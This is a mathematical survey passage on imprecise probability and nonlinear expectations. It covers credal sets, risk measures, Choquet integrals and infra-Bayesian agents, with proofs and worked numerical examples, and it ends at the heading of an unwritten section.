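With r = 0, this gives homogeneity, and writing f + r as an equal mixture of 2f and 2r gives translation. For superadditivity, let g′ = g + h(f) − h(g). Then g′ is as good as f, so the equal mixture of f and g′ has value at least h(f). By translation, the equal mixture of f and g has value at least ½h(f) + ½h(g), and doubling gives h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g). Monotonicity is a separate axiom.

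In the two-point example, e_2 is as good as 0.4 for certain. Mixing e_2 equally with e_1 gives ½ for certain, while mixing 0.4 equally with e_1 gives 0.2 + ½e_1, which has value only 0.3. Full independence therefore fails, because e_1 hedges e_2 but not a constant. Gilboa and Schmeidler's acts need not be continuous, so their measures are only finitely additive. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, the preference determines the closed, convex set of measures uniquely.

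*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses the same set to define two rankings. An act is objectively at least as good as another if every measure in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility, and subjectively at least as good if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. For some values of p between 0.2 and 0.6, e_1 has a higher expected utility than 0.3 for certain, and for others it has a lower one, so neither is objectively better. The sure amount is subjectively better because the minimum expected utility of e_1 is 0.2.

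Neither the axioms nor the theorem shows that a person has a set of measures in mind. Nehring (2016) argues that a representation theorem redescribes behaviour in a convenient form but does not explain it, and discusses Gilboa and Schmeidler's model in this light. Someone who is unsure about 10% of the data ranks bets on X by Huber's functional, 0.9μ_0(f) + 0.1 × the minimum of f. Someone who fully believes μ_0 but gives extra weight to the worst outcome ranks them the same way, so the two make identical choices.

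### Capital requirements and repeated uncertainty

Regulators need to know how much capital a bank should hold against a risky position. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, define the risk of a position as the amount of money that must be added to make it acceptable. If a position with payoff f is acceptable when its lower expectation h(f) is at least 0, the required amount is −h(f). In the two-point example, a position that pays 10 at the first point and −5 at the second has expectation 15p − 5. The lowest expectation is −2, at p = 0.2, so the position needs capital of 2.

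In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that correspond, after a change of sign, to those of a lower expectation. They used these properties to assess quantile-based methods and the margin rules of securities regulators and exchanges.

Quantile methods can penalise diversification. Suppose each of two independent bonds defaults with probability 4% and then loses 100, and a rule requires enough capital to cover losses with probability at least 95%. Neither bond needs any capital on its own. Together they avoid a loss with probability only 0.96², or about 92%, so holding both requires capital of 100. Superadditivity rules this out because it implies that the capital for a combined position never exceeds the sum of the separate requirements.

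Artzner and colleagues also showed that scenario-based methods can produce every coherent measure of risk. Each scenario is a probability measure, and the capital requirement is the largest expected loss over the chosen scenarios. The requirement depends entirely on which scenarios a regulator chooses, and the theorem does not help with that choice.

Peng used nonlinear expectations to study quantities that evolve over time. Suppose each of a series of payoffs has a mean between 0.2 and 0.6, and the set of possible distributions for each payoff does not depend on earlier payoffs. Under Peng's assumptions, the upper expectation of φ(average payoff) tends to the maximum of φ on [0.2, 0.6] for suitable continuous φ. With φ(v) = (v − 0.4)², the upper expectation tends to 0.04 and the lower expectation tends to 0. Averaging more payoffs reduces the random variation in the average but not the uncertainty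 about the mean.

Independence also depends on the order of the variables. Peng calls Y independent from X if the set of possible distributions of Y is the same after every value of X. Let X and Y each take the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities p/2, 1 − p and p/2, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.5. If Y comes second, the largest expectation of XY² is 0.5 given X = 1 and −0.4 given X = −1, because the distribution of Y that maximizes it can depend on X. The upper expectation of XY² over both steps is then 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.025. If X comes second, its mean is 0 whatever the value of Y, so the upper expectation is 0.

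These ideas lead to Peng's G-Brownian motion, a version of Brownian motion with uncertain variance. Its paths form a non-compact space, but *On the Representation Theorem of G-Expectations and Paths of G-Brownian Motion* (2009) shows that a weakly compact set of probability measures still represents the corresponding expectation.

### Penalties instead of sets

Positive homogeneity requires ten units of a position to be worth ten times as much as one, which is implausible for large positions because they may be hard to sell. In 2002, Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied replaced superadditivity and homogeneity with concavity, h(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ t·h(f) + (1 − t)h(g) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1. The lecture notes *Risk measures and robust optimization problems* also credit Marco Frittelli, Emanuela Rosazza Gianin and David Heath, among others, with developing the theory of risk measures after Artzner and colleagues.

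On a compact metric space the result is:

> Let h be a monotone, concave functional on C(X) with h(0) = 0 and h(f + r) = h(f) + r for every constant r. Then
>
> h(f) = the minimum of μ(f) + c(μ) over all probability measures μ,
>
> where c(μ) is the supremum of h(g) − μ(g) over all g in C(X).

The penalty c(μ) is never negative, since g = 0 contributes 0, but it can be infinite. Its definition implies that h(f) ≤ μ(f) + c(μ) for every μ. We must find a μ for which equality holds, which we can do by reducing the problem to the homogeneous case.

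Fix f and let

k(g) = the limit of (h(f + tg) − h(f))/t as t decreases to 0.

By concavity, this quotient can only grow as t decreases, and it never exceeds ‖g‖, so the limit exists. At t = 1 the quotient is h(f + g) − h(f), so k(g) ≥ h(f + g) − h(f). The functional k is monotone and positively homogeneous and satisfies k(g + r) = k(g) + r. It is superadditive because

h(f + t(g_1 + g_2)) ≥ ½h(f + 2tg_1) + ½h(f + 2tg_2),

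and we can subtract h(f), divide by t and take limits.

By the representation theorem for lower expectations, some probability measure μ satisfies μ(g) ≥ k(g) for every g. Hence μ(g) ≥ h(f + g) − h(f). Replacing g by g − f gives h(g) − μ(g) ≤ h(f) − μ(f) for every g, so the supremum that defines c(μ) is attained at f, and h(f) = μ(f) + c(μ).

The function c is convex and weak-* lower semicontinuous because it is a supremum of weak-* continuous affine functions of μ. It is also the smallest penalty that represents h. A credal set K is the special case in which c is 0 on K and infinite outside it. In general, a measure μ determines the value of f only if its expectation of f is low enough to offset its penalty.

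Consider again a space with two points, let p be the probability of the first, and set c = (p − ½)². The value of a bet that pays s at the first point and 0 at the second is the minimum of sp + (p − ½)². For 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 the minimum occurs at p = ½ − s/2, and for larger s it occurs at p = 0. The resulting values are:

| Payoff s | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising p | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
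| Value of the bet | 0.0475 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value divided by s | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

For small stakes the person behaves almost as if p were ½, but for large stakes the worst case dominates. No credal set can produce this change, because homogeneity would make the last row constant.

In 2006, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini derived such functionals from axioms on preferences, weakening Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom further. Their version requires that if f is preferred to g when both are mixed with one constant act, f is still preferred when both are mixed with another constant act in the same proportions. Changing the proportions may reverse the ranking because it changes the size of the stakes.

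A common choice of c is θ times the relative entropy of μ with respect to a reference measure μ_0, where θ > 0. Relative entropy measures how much μ departs from μ_0. The minimum then has the closed form −θ ln μ_0(e^(−f/θ)). The person needs to specify only μ_0 and θ, but must justify both. In infra-Bayesianism, a pair of a measure and a number also gives f a value equal to an expectation plus a constant, but the measure may have a total mass other than 1.

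### What event probabilities leave out

The probabilities of events determine a single measure. The lowest probabilities of events determine a credal set on a space with two points, but on a space with three points, different credal sets can have the same lowest probabilities.

Suppose a box contains black, yellow and white balls, with equally many black and white ones, and nothing else is known about its contents. Peng uses an example of this kind with tighter bounds. The possible probabilities of black, yellow and white are

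(p/2, 1 − p, p/2) with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1,

which form the segment between (0, 1, 0) and (½, 0, ½). A bet f pays 0 for black, 1 for yellow and 2 for white. Its expectation is (1 − p) + p = 1 for every p, so its lower expectation is 1, and so is its upper expectation. The person knows the fair price exactly.

Let ℓ(A) be the lowest probability of an event A over this credal set. Each single colour has ℓ = 0, as does "black or white". The events "black or yellow" and "yellow or white" have ℓ = ½, because p/2 is at most ½. The belief (½, ½, 0) satisfies all these bounds, but it is not in the original credal set, because it gives black and white different probabilities. Under this belief, the expectation of f is only ½.

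The measures that satisfy μ(A) ≥ ℓ(A) for every event A form the core of ℓ. Here the core contains every belief that gives black and white at most ½ each. It differs from the original credal set but has the same lowest probability for every event. The core no longer reflects the fact that black and white are equally likely, because that fact concerns the expectation of 1_white − 1_black, not the probability of any single event. For this reason Peng treats expectation rather than probability as the primitive notion.

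The loss is smaller when the bounds are tight. Peng's box has 100 balls, including 20 to 25 black balls and the same number of white ones, so p lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The expectation of f is still exactly 1, but the lowest probabilities of events give a lower bound of only 0.95.

### Choquet's integral

There is another way to generalise expectation, which starts from events. A capacity is a function ℓ of events with ℓ(∅) = 0 and ℓ(X) = 1 that never decreases as the event grows. It need not be additive. Gustave Choquet introduced an integral for capacities in "Theory of Capacities", which appeared in a journal volume for 1953–54. For f ≥ 0,

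the Choquet integral of f = ∫ℓ(f ≥ b)db, with b from 0 to ∞.

For other bounded f, one adds a constant to make f non-negative and subtracts it from the integral afterwards. If ℓ is a probability measure, the integral is the ordinary expectation, computed in horizontal layers as in the proof of the Riesz–Markov theorem. For the box and the bet f = (0, 1, 2), the layer between 0 and 1 contributes ℓ(yellow or white) = ½ and the layer between 1 and 2 contributes ℓ(white) = 0. The integral is therefore ½, although the lower expectation is 1.

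Two functions f and g are comonotone if there are no outcomes x and y with f(x) > f(y) and g(x) < g(y). In 1986, David Schmeidler proved that a monotone functional h on bounded functions, with value 1 at the constant function 1, is a Choquet integral exactly when h(f + g) = h(f) + h(g) for all comonotone f and g. Comonotone bets cannot hedge each other, so a Choquet integral can fail to be additive only when hedging is possible.

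On a finite set the proof is short. Comonotone additivity gives h(tf) = t·h(f) for rational t ≥ 0, because multiples of f are comonotone with f, and monotonicity extends this to real t. List the outcomes so that 0 ≤ f(x_1) ≤ … ≤ f(x_n), put f(x_0) = 0, and let A_k contain x_k, …, x_n. Then

f = Σ (f(x_k) − f(x_{k−1}))·1_{A_k}, summed over k = 1, …, n.

Every term increases along the list, so the terms are comonotone and h is additive on them. Setting ℓ(A) = h(1_A) then gives the Choquet integral. Conversely, a single ordering of the outcomes works for both functions in a comonotone pair, so the same formula shows that the Choquet integral is additive on the pair.

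The lower expectation for the box is not a Choquet integral. The bet f is the sum of the indicators of "yellow or white" and "white", which are comonotone and have lower expectations ½ and 0. If the lower expectation were a Choquet integral, h(f) would be ½, but it is 1. Conversely, some Choquet integrals are not lower expectations. One example is the quantile rule for the two bonds, which corresponds to the capacity that gives an event the value 1 if its probability is at least 95% and 0 otherwise.

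A Choquet integral on a finite set is a lower expectation exactly when its capacity is convex, which means that

ℓ(A ∪ B) + ℓ(A ∩ B) ≥ ℓ(A) + ℓ(B) for all events A and B.

Superadditivity implies this inequality, because 1_A + 1_B is also the sum of the comonotone indicators of A ∪ B and A ∩ B. Now suppose ℓ is convex. List the outcomes as ω_1, …, ω_n from the highest value of f to the lowest, let B_k be the set of the first k, and define a belief p by p(ω_k) = ℓ(B_k) − ℓ(B_{k−1}). The expectation of f under p is its Choquet integral. To show that p is in the core, take an event A whose last member on the list is ω_k. Convexity applied to A and B_{k−1} gives ℓ(A) − ℓ(A \ {ω_k}) ≤ p(ω_k). Removing the members of A one by one, starting with the last on the list, therefore gives ℓ(A) ≤ p(A).

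Every belief in the core gives f an expectation at least as large as the Choquet integral, because it assigns each event "f ≥ b" a probability of at least ℓ(f ≥ b). So the integral is the minimum expectation over the core. The capacity for the box is convex, and this construction produces (½, ½, 0).

Capacities are convenient when a person's information consists of bounds on the probabilities of events. They cannot express other linear constraints, such as "these two colours are equally likely" or "this bet has expectation 1", but the functionals on C(X) that represent credal sets can express them all.

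### Missing probability in universal agents

Wyeth and Hutter apply Choquet integrals to AIXI's incomplete hypotheses, whose predictions stop partway through a history. If the missing probability represents ignorance rather than death, such a hypothesis is compatible with every distribution of that probability over the continuations of the history so far. The resulting capacity is convex, so the Choquet integral of the utility equals the minimum expected utility over the capacity's core, the set of probability measures compatible with the hypothesis. In effect, the agent assigns the missing probability to the worst continuations.

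If an agent's rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices if 0 is not a possible reward. In the earlier example with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 either gives a reward of 2 or ends the history, with equal probability. Under the death interpretation, action 1 is worth 1 and action 2 is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is larger. The lowest possible reward is 1, so every continuation is worth at least as much as a reward of 1 at each step, which gives 1 in total. The surviving histories add 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, for a value of 4/3, so the agent now prefers action 2. If 0 is added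 to the possible rewards, the agent prefers action 1 again, even if no hypothesis ever predicts a reward of 0.

The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the hypothesis and a continuous, non-negative utility from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter do not think this advantage justifies pessimism, since ignorance about a continuation is not in itself a reason to expect the worst one. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, which would give the agent a single measure again.

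## Since 2020: infradistributions as concave functionals

A Bayesian agent can learn its environment if its prior gives the true environment positive probability. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose hypotheses are all incomplete. In this theory, a belief is an infradistribution, which is a monotone, concave and normalised functional. Unlike a lower expectation, an infradistribution need not be homogeneous, and adding a constant to a function need not add the same constant to the functional's value.

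### Hypotheses that leave something out

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, equally likely at first. Under both, the symbols of the history are independent. Each symbol is 1 with probability 0.4 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. The true probability is 0.6. If 60 of the first 100 symbols are 1s, the posterior odds are about ten billion to one in favour of the first hypothesis. The agent is then almost certain of a false hypothesis, and more data will usually make it more certain.

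Adding hypotheses helps only up to a point. Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) notes that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses, so the true environment can be among them only if it is simpler than the forecaster. But a very complex environment may still have simple features, and we can require the forecaster to learn those.

Kosoy calls a convex set M of beliefs about the history an incomplete model. For example, M could contain every belief under which the second symbol certainly repeats the first, the fourth repeats the third, and so on. This model doesn't constrain the symbols at odd times. Another model, for the symbols 0, 1 and 2, requires each symbol to have probability at least 0.1 at every step. It covers any process observed through a sensor that outputs a uniformly random symbol with probability 0.3. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective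 Oracles* (2026) uses models that put a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next symbol is 1, where both bounds can depend on the history so far.

Kosoy's main theorem is that for any countable collection of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model in the collection that contains the true measure. Converging to a model means converging to the closed set of beliefs that the model allows after the symbols seen so far. The theorem holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing the symbols that the model leaves open.

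Convergence here refers to the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. The distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between their expectations of f, over all f for which ‖f‖ plus the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of |f(x) − f(y)|/d(x, y). On P(X) this metric gives the weak-* topology. One has to rescale the metric as time passes, because all forecasts that respect the first n symbols approach the point mass at the actual history as n grows, so every forecaster would succeed under a fixed metric. At time n, the rescaled distance between two histories depends on how long after n they first differ.

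Convergence in total variation would be too strong a requirement. For the model with repeated symbols, suppose the forecast at time n gives each later pair probability 1 − 1/n of matching, independently of the others. The probability that the next ten pairs all match is 0.904 for n = 100 and 0.990 for n = 1000, and the forecasts converge to the model in the weak-* sense. But every forecast gives probability 0 to the event that all later pairs match, which is certain under the model, so the total variation distance is always 1.

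The proof treats forecasts as prices in a market where gamblers bet on continuous functions of the history. A fixed-point theorem gives a belief whose prices leave the gamblers as a group with no profit, so no single gambler with a limited budget can win without limit. The proof assigns to each model M some gamblers who bet when the forecast μ is outside M. For such a μ, the separation theorem gives a continuous f whose expectation under every belief in M exceeds μ(f), so buying f at the price μ(f) is profitable on average if the true measure is in M. If the forecasts did not converge to M, these gamblers could win an unlimited amount.

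The theorem covers forecasting but not the choice of actions. In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, began a theory that covers both. (Diffractor is Alexander Appel's pseudonym, and Vanessa is Kosoy.)

### A measure and a number

One difficulty with using credal sets as beliefs is that an agent may abandon its own plans when it learns something.

Suppose there are three outcomes, and let K be the set of mixtures of the beliefs (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The agent receives 1 if the outcome is 3. Otherwise it must choose between bet A, which pays 0.95 at outcome 1, and bet B, which pays 1 at outcome 2. If it plans to choose A, its expected payoff is 0.76 under the first belief and 0.595 under the second, so its lower expectation is 0.595. For B the expected payoffs are 0.2 and 0.9, so the lower expectation is 0.2, and the agent plans to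 choose A.

The agent then learns that the outcome is not 3. Conditioning each belief on this gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) on the remaining two outcomes. The lower expectation is now 0.19 for A and 0.2 for B, so it switches to B, although nothing unexpected has happened.

The second belief is responsible. Before the agent learned anything, this belief promised a payoff of 1 with probability 0.5 whichever bet the agent chose, which made it a relatively good case for A. Conditioning discards that payoff. Appel and Kosoy keep it, by replacing each belief with a pair consisting of its restriction to outcomes 1 and 2, without rescaling, and the expected payoff from outcome 3:

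((0.8, 0.2), 0) and ((0.1, 0.4), 0.5).

An a-measure is a pair (m, b) of a non-negative measure m and a number b ≥ 0. Let C(X,[0,1]) be the set of continuous functions on X with values between 0 and 1. The a-measure (m, b) assigns each f in C(X,[0,1]) the value m(f) + b, and a set of a-measures assigns f the infimum of these values, written h(f).

For the two a-measures above, h(0.95, 0) = 0.595 and h(0, 1) = 0.2. The agent gave the two plans these same values at the start, so it still prefers A.

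This h is not homogeneous:

- h(1, 0) is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.1 + 0.5, which is 0.6.
- h(0.5, 0) is the smaller of 0.4 and 0.05 + 0.5, which is 0.4, not 0.3.

Halving the bet leaves the 0.5 in the second pair unchanged, so the first pair gives the worst case for small bets. The worst case switches to the second pair at a payoff of 5/7, where both pairs give 4/7.

Adding a constant to f does not always raise h(f) by the same amount either. For example, h(0.9, 0) = 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59, but h(1, 0.1) = 0.1 + 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.64. Both payoffs rise by 0.1, but the value rises by only 0.05 because the measure (0.1, 0.4) has total mass 0.5. This cannot happen with the penalty functions of Föllmer and Schied, because they add a number to the expectation under a probability measure.

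### Signed pairs and the conditions on a set

Many sets of pairs give the same h. Appel and Kosoy choose the largest set for each h by adding every pair that does not lower h(f) for any f. In the example, we can add ((0.3, 0.2), 0.5) because its value exceeds that of ((0.8, 0.2), 0) by 0.5 − 0.5f(1), which is never negative. The difference between the two pairs is ((−0.5, 0), 0.5), whose measure has a negative part.

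They therefore work with signed pairs, which they call sa-measures. A signed pair (m, b) has m in M(X) and satisfies m(f) + b ≥ 0 for every f in C(X,[0,1]). Equivalently, b is at least the mass of the negative part of m, since f can be close to 1 where m is negative and close to 0 elsewhere. A minimal point of a set H of signed pairs is a member that is not the sum of another member and a nonzero signed pair. An infradistribution is a set H of signed pairs with these properties:

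- H is non-empty, closed and convex. Taking the closure or the convex hull of a set does not change h, so one may as well do both.
- H is upper-complete, meaning that a member plus any signed pair is again a member. These additions do not change h either.
- Every minimal point of H is an a-measure. This makes h monotone.
- h is uniformly continuous, so functions that are uniformly close have close values.
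- h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, as for a probability measure.

The minimal points determine h, because every member of H is a minimal point plus a signed pair. Appel and Kosoy prove this with Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, and suggest that one might avoid it. The following argument does so on a compact metric space. Let the size of a signed pair (m, b) be ½m(X) + b. This is at least half the total variation of m, so only (0, 0) has size 0. Given a member p of H, consider the members q for which p − q is a signed pair. Their sizes are at most the size of p, which bounds their measures and numbers. They also form a closed set, so the set is compact by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. A member q of smallest size in this set is a minimal point, since subtracting a nonzero signed pair from q would give a smaller member of the set.

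If a set satisfies every condition except the last, one can normalise it by subtracting h(0) from each number b and then dividing each pair by h(1) − h(0), unless h(0) = h(1). In that case, by monotonicity, every f has the same value, so it makes no difference what the agent does.

Appel and Kosoy call an infradistribution bounded if the masses of its minimal points have a common bound, which is equivalent to h being Lipschitz. Uniform continuity is a weaker condition. For example, let X be a single point, so that f is a number t in [0,1], and let h(t) = √t. The minimal points are the tangent lines to this curve. The tangent at t = 0.01 has slope 5 and b = 0.05, and the tangent at t = 0.0001 has slope 50 and b = 0.005. These slopes are the masses, and they grow without bound as t approaches 0. Lipschitz functionals can converge uniformly to this h, so requiring a Lipschitz condition would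 make the space of infradistributions incomplete.

### The duality theorem

The two descriptions of an infradistribution, as a set and as a functional, are equivalent on a compact metric space:

Each infradistribution H gives a functional h on C(X,[0,1]) that is monotone, concave and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Each such functional comes from exactly one infradistribution, the set of all pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f in C(X,[0,1]).

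(Extending the theorem to spaces that are not compact required a later correction.)

The functional h is concave because it is the infimum, over all pairs (m, b), of m(f) + b, which is affine in f. It is monotone because only the minimal points affect the infimum, and their measures are non-negative. The other properties are part of the definition of H.

Now we start from h and let H be the set in the theorem. Its members are signed pairs because h ≥ 0. Closed linear inequalities define H, so H is closed and convex. Adding a signed pair to a member of H preserves each inequality.

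To show that H gives back h, fix f_0 and ε > 0. The pairs (f, t) with t ≤ h(f) form a closed, convex set in C(X) × ℝ, and (f_0, h(f_0) + ε) lies outside it. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a continuous linear functional separates the two. The dual of C(X) is M(X), so this functional has the form ct − m(f) with m in M(X), and for some number k

ct − m(f) ≤ k < c(h(f_0) + ε) − m(f_0) whenever t ≤ h(f).

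Letting t tend to −∞ shows that c ≥ 0, and setting f = f_0 rules out c = 0. Dividing by c gives a pair (m/c, k/c) in H whose value at f_0 is below h(f_0) + ε. Since ε is arbitrary, the infimum over H at f_0 is h(f_0).

The minimal points of H must also be a-measures. Let (m, b) be in H, and suppose the negative part of m has mass r > 0. Choose a continuous g between 0 and 1 that is nearly 1 on the negative part and nearly 0 on the positive part m⁺, up to a small error in each expectation. Since h is monotone,

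h(f) ≤ h(max(f, g)) ≤ m(max(f, g)) + b,

and the right side is at most m⁺(f) − r + b plus a small error. So (m⁺, b − r) is also in H. The difference between (m, b) and this pair is a nonzero signed pair, and (m, b) is therefore not minimal.

Uniqueness is where the proof needs the fact that the weak-* dual of M(X) is C(X). Suppose H is an infradistribution with functional h, and (m_0, b_0) is outside H. Since H is weak-* closed and convex, some weak-* continuous linear functional Λ has a smaller value at (m_0, b_0) than its infimum over H. By the description of the dual,

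Λ(m, b) = m(g) + cb for some g in C(X) and some number c.

Λ is nonnegative on every signed pair. Otherwise, since H is upper-complete, adding large multiples of a pair on which Λ is negative would make Λ unbounded below on H. Applying this to the pairs (δ_x, 0) and (−δ_x, 1) gives 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ c for every x. If c were 0, Λ would be 0 everywhere and could not separate (m_0, b_0) from H. So c > 0, and f = g/c is continuous with values in [0, 1] and satisfies m_0(f) + b_0 < h(f). Thus a pair lies outside H exactly when it violates one of the inequalities in the theorem, so h determines H.

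For a given m, the smallest b for which (m, b) belongs to H is the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over f in C(X,[0,1]). Up to signs, this is the Legendre–Fenchel transform from convex analysis, so Appel and Kosoy call the theorem LF-duality. In the two-point example, m = (0.45, 0.3) is halfway between the two original measures. The supremum for this m is 0.25, halfway between the two original numbers, and is attained at f = (5/7, 0).

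### The choice of topology

Appel and Kosoy first used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric on M(X) and later replaced it with the weak-* topology. The metric induces the weak-* topology on P(X), but not on all of M(X) when X is infinite.

They avoid total variation partly because the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … stay far from the point mass at 1 under it, as do beliefs that differ only about the very distant future from each other. They argue that requiring closeness in total variation amounts to requiring that one of the agent's hypotheses match the environment perfectly, and in a non-realizable setting none does. In the weak-* topology, a hypothesis only has to be accurate for a long time, and this time can grow. They compare this to discounting, under which late rewards hardly matter. They also want compactness and a manageable dual space.

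The duality theorem would fail if closure were taken in total variation. On [0,1], let K_0 again be the set of beliefs that give the point 1 probability 0. Both K_0 and P([0,1]) are convex and closed in total variation, and both have lower expectation min f for every continuous f, but only P([0,1]) contains δ_1. They still differ after upper completion, because the functional (m, b) ↦ m([0,1)) + b is continuous in total variation and non-negative on signed pairs, and it equals 1 on K_0 but 0 at (δ_1, 0). Two different closed, upper-complete sets can therefore define the same functional on continuous functions.

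Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that much of the mathematics is not new. They describe the results about positive functionals, minimal points and uniqueness as fairly elementary, and expect that convex analysis already has more general versions. They learned of imprecise probability and Peng's nonlinear expectations only after developing their own theory. They say their new contributions are the extra number b, which makes updating dynamically consistent, and the connection to environments and reinforcement learning.

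### Updating

Suppose the agent learns that an event Z has occurred. To value a bet f on Z, it needs a function g that says what it would have received outside Z. It can then use h to value the function that equals f on Z and g elsewhere. More generally, let L be a continuous function from X to [0,1], where L(x) is the probability of the observation if the outcome is x. The updated functional is

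h′(f) = [h(Lf + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)] / [h(L + (1 − L)g) − h((1 − L)g)].

For a single probability measure μ, the terms with g cancel and h′(f) = μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown probability x of heads, with a uniform prior on [0,1]. If one toss comes up heads, then L(x) = x and the expected value of x rises from 1/2 to (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

The update replaces each pair (m, b) in the set with (Lm, b + m((1 − L)g)) and then normalises. The measure loses the part that the observation rules out, and b gains the integral of g over that part.

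When h is not linear, g can affect the result. In the example with three outcomes, the agent learns that the outcome is not 3. The updated values of two simple bets are:

| Bet | If outcome 3 pays 1 | If outcome 3 pays 0 | Conditioning each belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at outcome 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 at outcome 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the first column, the normalisation changes nothing. In the second, h(L) is 0.5, so the pairs become ((1.6, 0.4), 0) and ((0.2, 0.8), 0). The agent's preference between the two bets depends on a payoff it can no longer receive. Each column still preserves the ranking of the corresponding plans at the start, because h′ is an increasing function of the value h gave the whole plan. Beliefs and payoffs are therefore harder to separate than in Bayesian theory, where two agents with the same prior and the same evidence have the same posterior.

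The denominator of h′ takes the place of the probability of the observation and measures how much is at stake if the observation occurs. In the example, it is 1 if outcome 3 pays 1, and 0.5 if outcome 3 pays 0. Suppose an agent's prior gives weight ½ to this infradistribution and ½ to the probability measure (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), whose denominator is 0.5 for every g. As in Bayes' rule, an update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its denominator and rescales. If outcome 3 pays 1, the infradistribution's weight rises to 2/3 and the measure's falls to 1/3. If outcome 3 pays 0, the weights stay equal.

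The denominator can also be 0. If the credal set contains all beliefs on the three outcomes and outcome 3 pays 0, the worst case before the update is always outcome 3. No bet on the other two outcomes can improve that worst case, so the update fails. A hypothesis whose update fails this way drops out of a mixture.

The function L has to be continuous because h is defined only for continuous functions. For a sharp event Z, this means the indicator of Z must be continuous. The event that a history starts with a given finite prefix has a continuous indicator, so an agent with finitely many actions and observations can always update on what it has seen. It cannot update on "a 1 occurs at some time" as a single event, but it observes this event only through a prefix that contains a 1.

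On [0,1], updating on "x is below ½" would be ambiguous. Let K_1 be the set of all finite mixtures of the point masses at ½ − 1/n for n ≥ 2, and let K_2 be its closure, which contains δ_½. K_1 and K_2 have the same h, but every belief in K_1 gives the event probability 1, while δ_½ gives it probability 0. The result would therefore depend on which set one starts from. The agent can instead update on the reading of an imprecise instrument, with an L that is, for example, 1 up to 0.4 and then falls linearly to 0 at 0.6. To derive the formula for such an L, Appel and Kosoy add a second coordinate that records whether the observation occurred. The event that it occurred has a continuous indicator on the larger space.

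### Best policies in the worst case

The notation of the 2020 work is out of date, and Diffractor and Vanessa recommend that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's "Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism" instead. In 2025 Gelb gave a detailed proof that best policies exist when hypotheses are credal sets.

Let E be a set of environments. For a policy π, let Λ(π) be the closed convex hull of the beliefs that π produces as the environment varies over E. Gelb calls Λ a crisp causal law. The agent has a continuous loss function ℓ on histories and wants to minimise the largest expectation of ℓ over Λ(π). This is the same as maximising the lower expectation of the utility function −ℓ.

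The largest expectation exists because Λ(π) is weak-* compact. Λ is also continuous. If two policies make the same choices in the first T steps, then in every environment they give each prefix of length T the same probability. The expectations of any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 under the two policies therefore differ by at most (1/2)^(T+1), which is less than 0.001 for T = 9. This bound is the same for every environment in E, so it also holds for mixtures and limits. Each belief in one of the two credal sets is therefore within this distance of some belief in the other.

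The worst-case expected loss is therefore a continuous function of the policy. If two policies agree for T steps, their worst-case losses differ by at most the largest difference in ℓ between histories with the same first T steps. The set of policies is compact, so some policy minimises the worst-case loss. The set of minimisers is closed. The same holds if the agent has a prior over countably many laws and minimises the average of the worst-case losses, since ℓ is continuous and therefore bounded.

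Gelb introduces the distance between credal sets through total variation, but the proof that Λ is continuous uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. Under total variation, Λ is not continuous, even with a single environment. The earlier policies that switch from action 0 to action 1 at time T are a counterexample, since their beliefs stay at total variation distance 1 from the belief under the limit policy. The theorem and its consequences are correct with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric.

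Deterministic policies do as well as randomised ones in a single environment, but randomising can lower the worst-case expected loss over a set of environments. Suppose action 0 has loss 0 and action 1 has loss 1 in one environment, and the losses are reversed in another. Each action has a worst-case loss of 1, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected loss of ½. Gelb keeps the policies deterministic and makes "use this random device" one of the actions. The environment then determines how the device behaves, so a hypothesis can include the possibility that the device is biased or insecure.

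Gelb also proves that if some family of policies learns a countable collection of laws, then policies that are optimal for a prior giving every law in the collection positive weight also learn it. A family has one policy for each discount factor γ, and it learns a collection if its regret under each law tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The regret of a policy under a law is its worst-case loss minus the smallest worst-case loss of any policy.

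The proof uses only the weighted average of regret over the laws. With losses between 0 and 1, this average tends to 0 for the learning family because finitely many laws carry almost all the weight. An optimal policy minimizes average regret, so its average regret also tends to 0. If a law has weight 0.01 and the average regret is 0.0001, then the regret under that law is at most 0.01. The result does not establish which collections are learnable, and a law with a very small weight may take very long to learn.

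### A finite implementation

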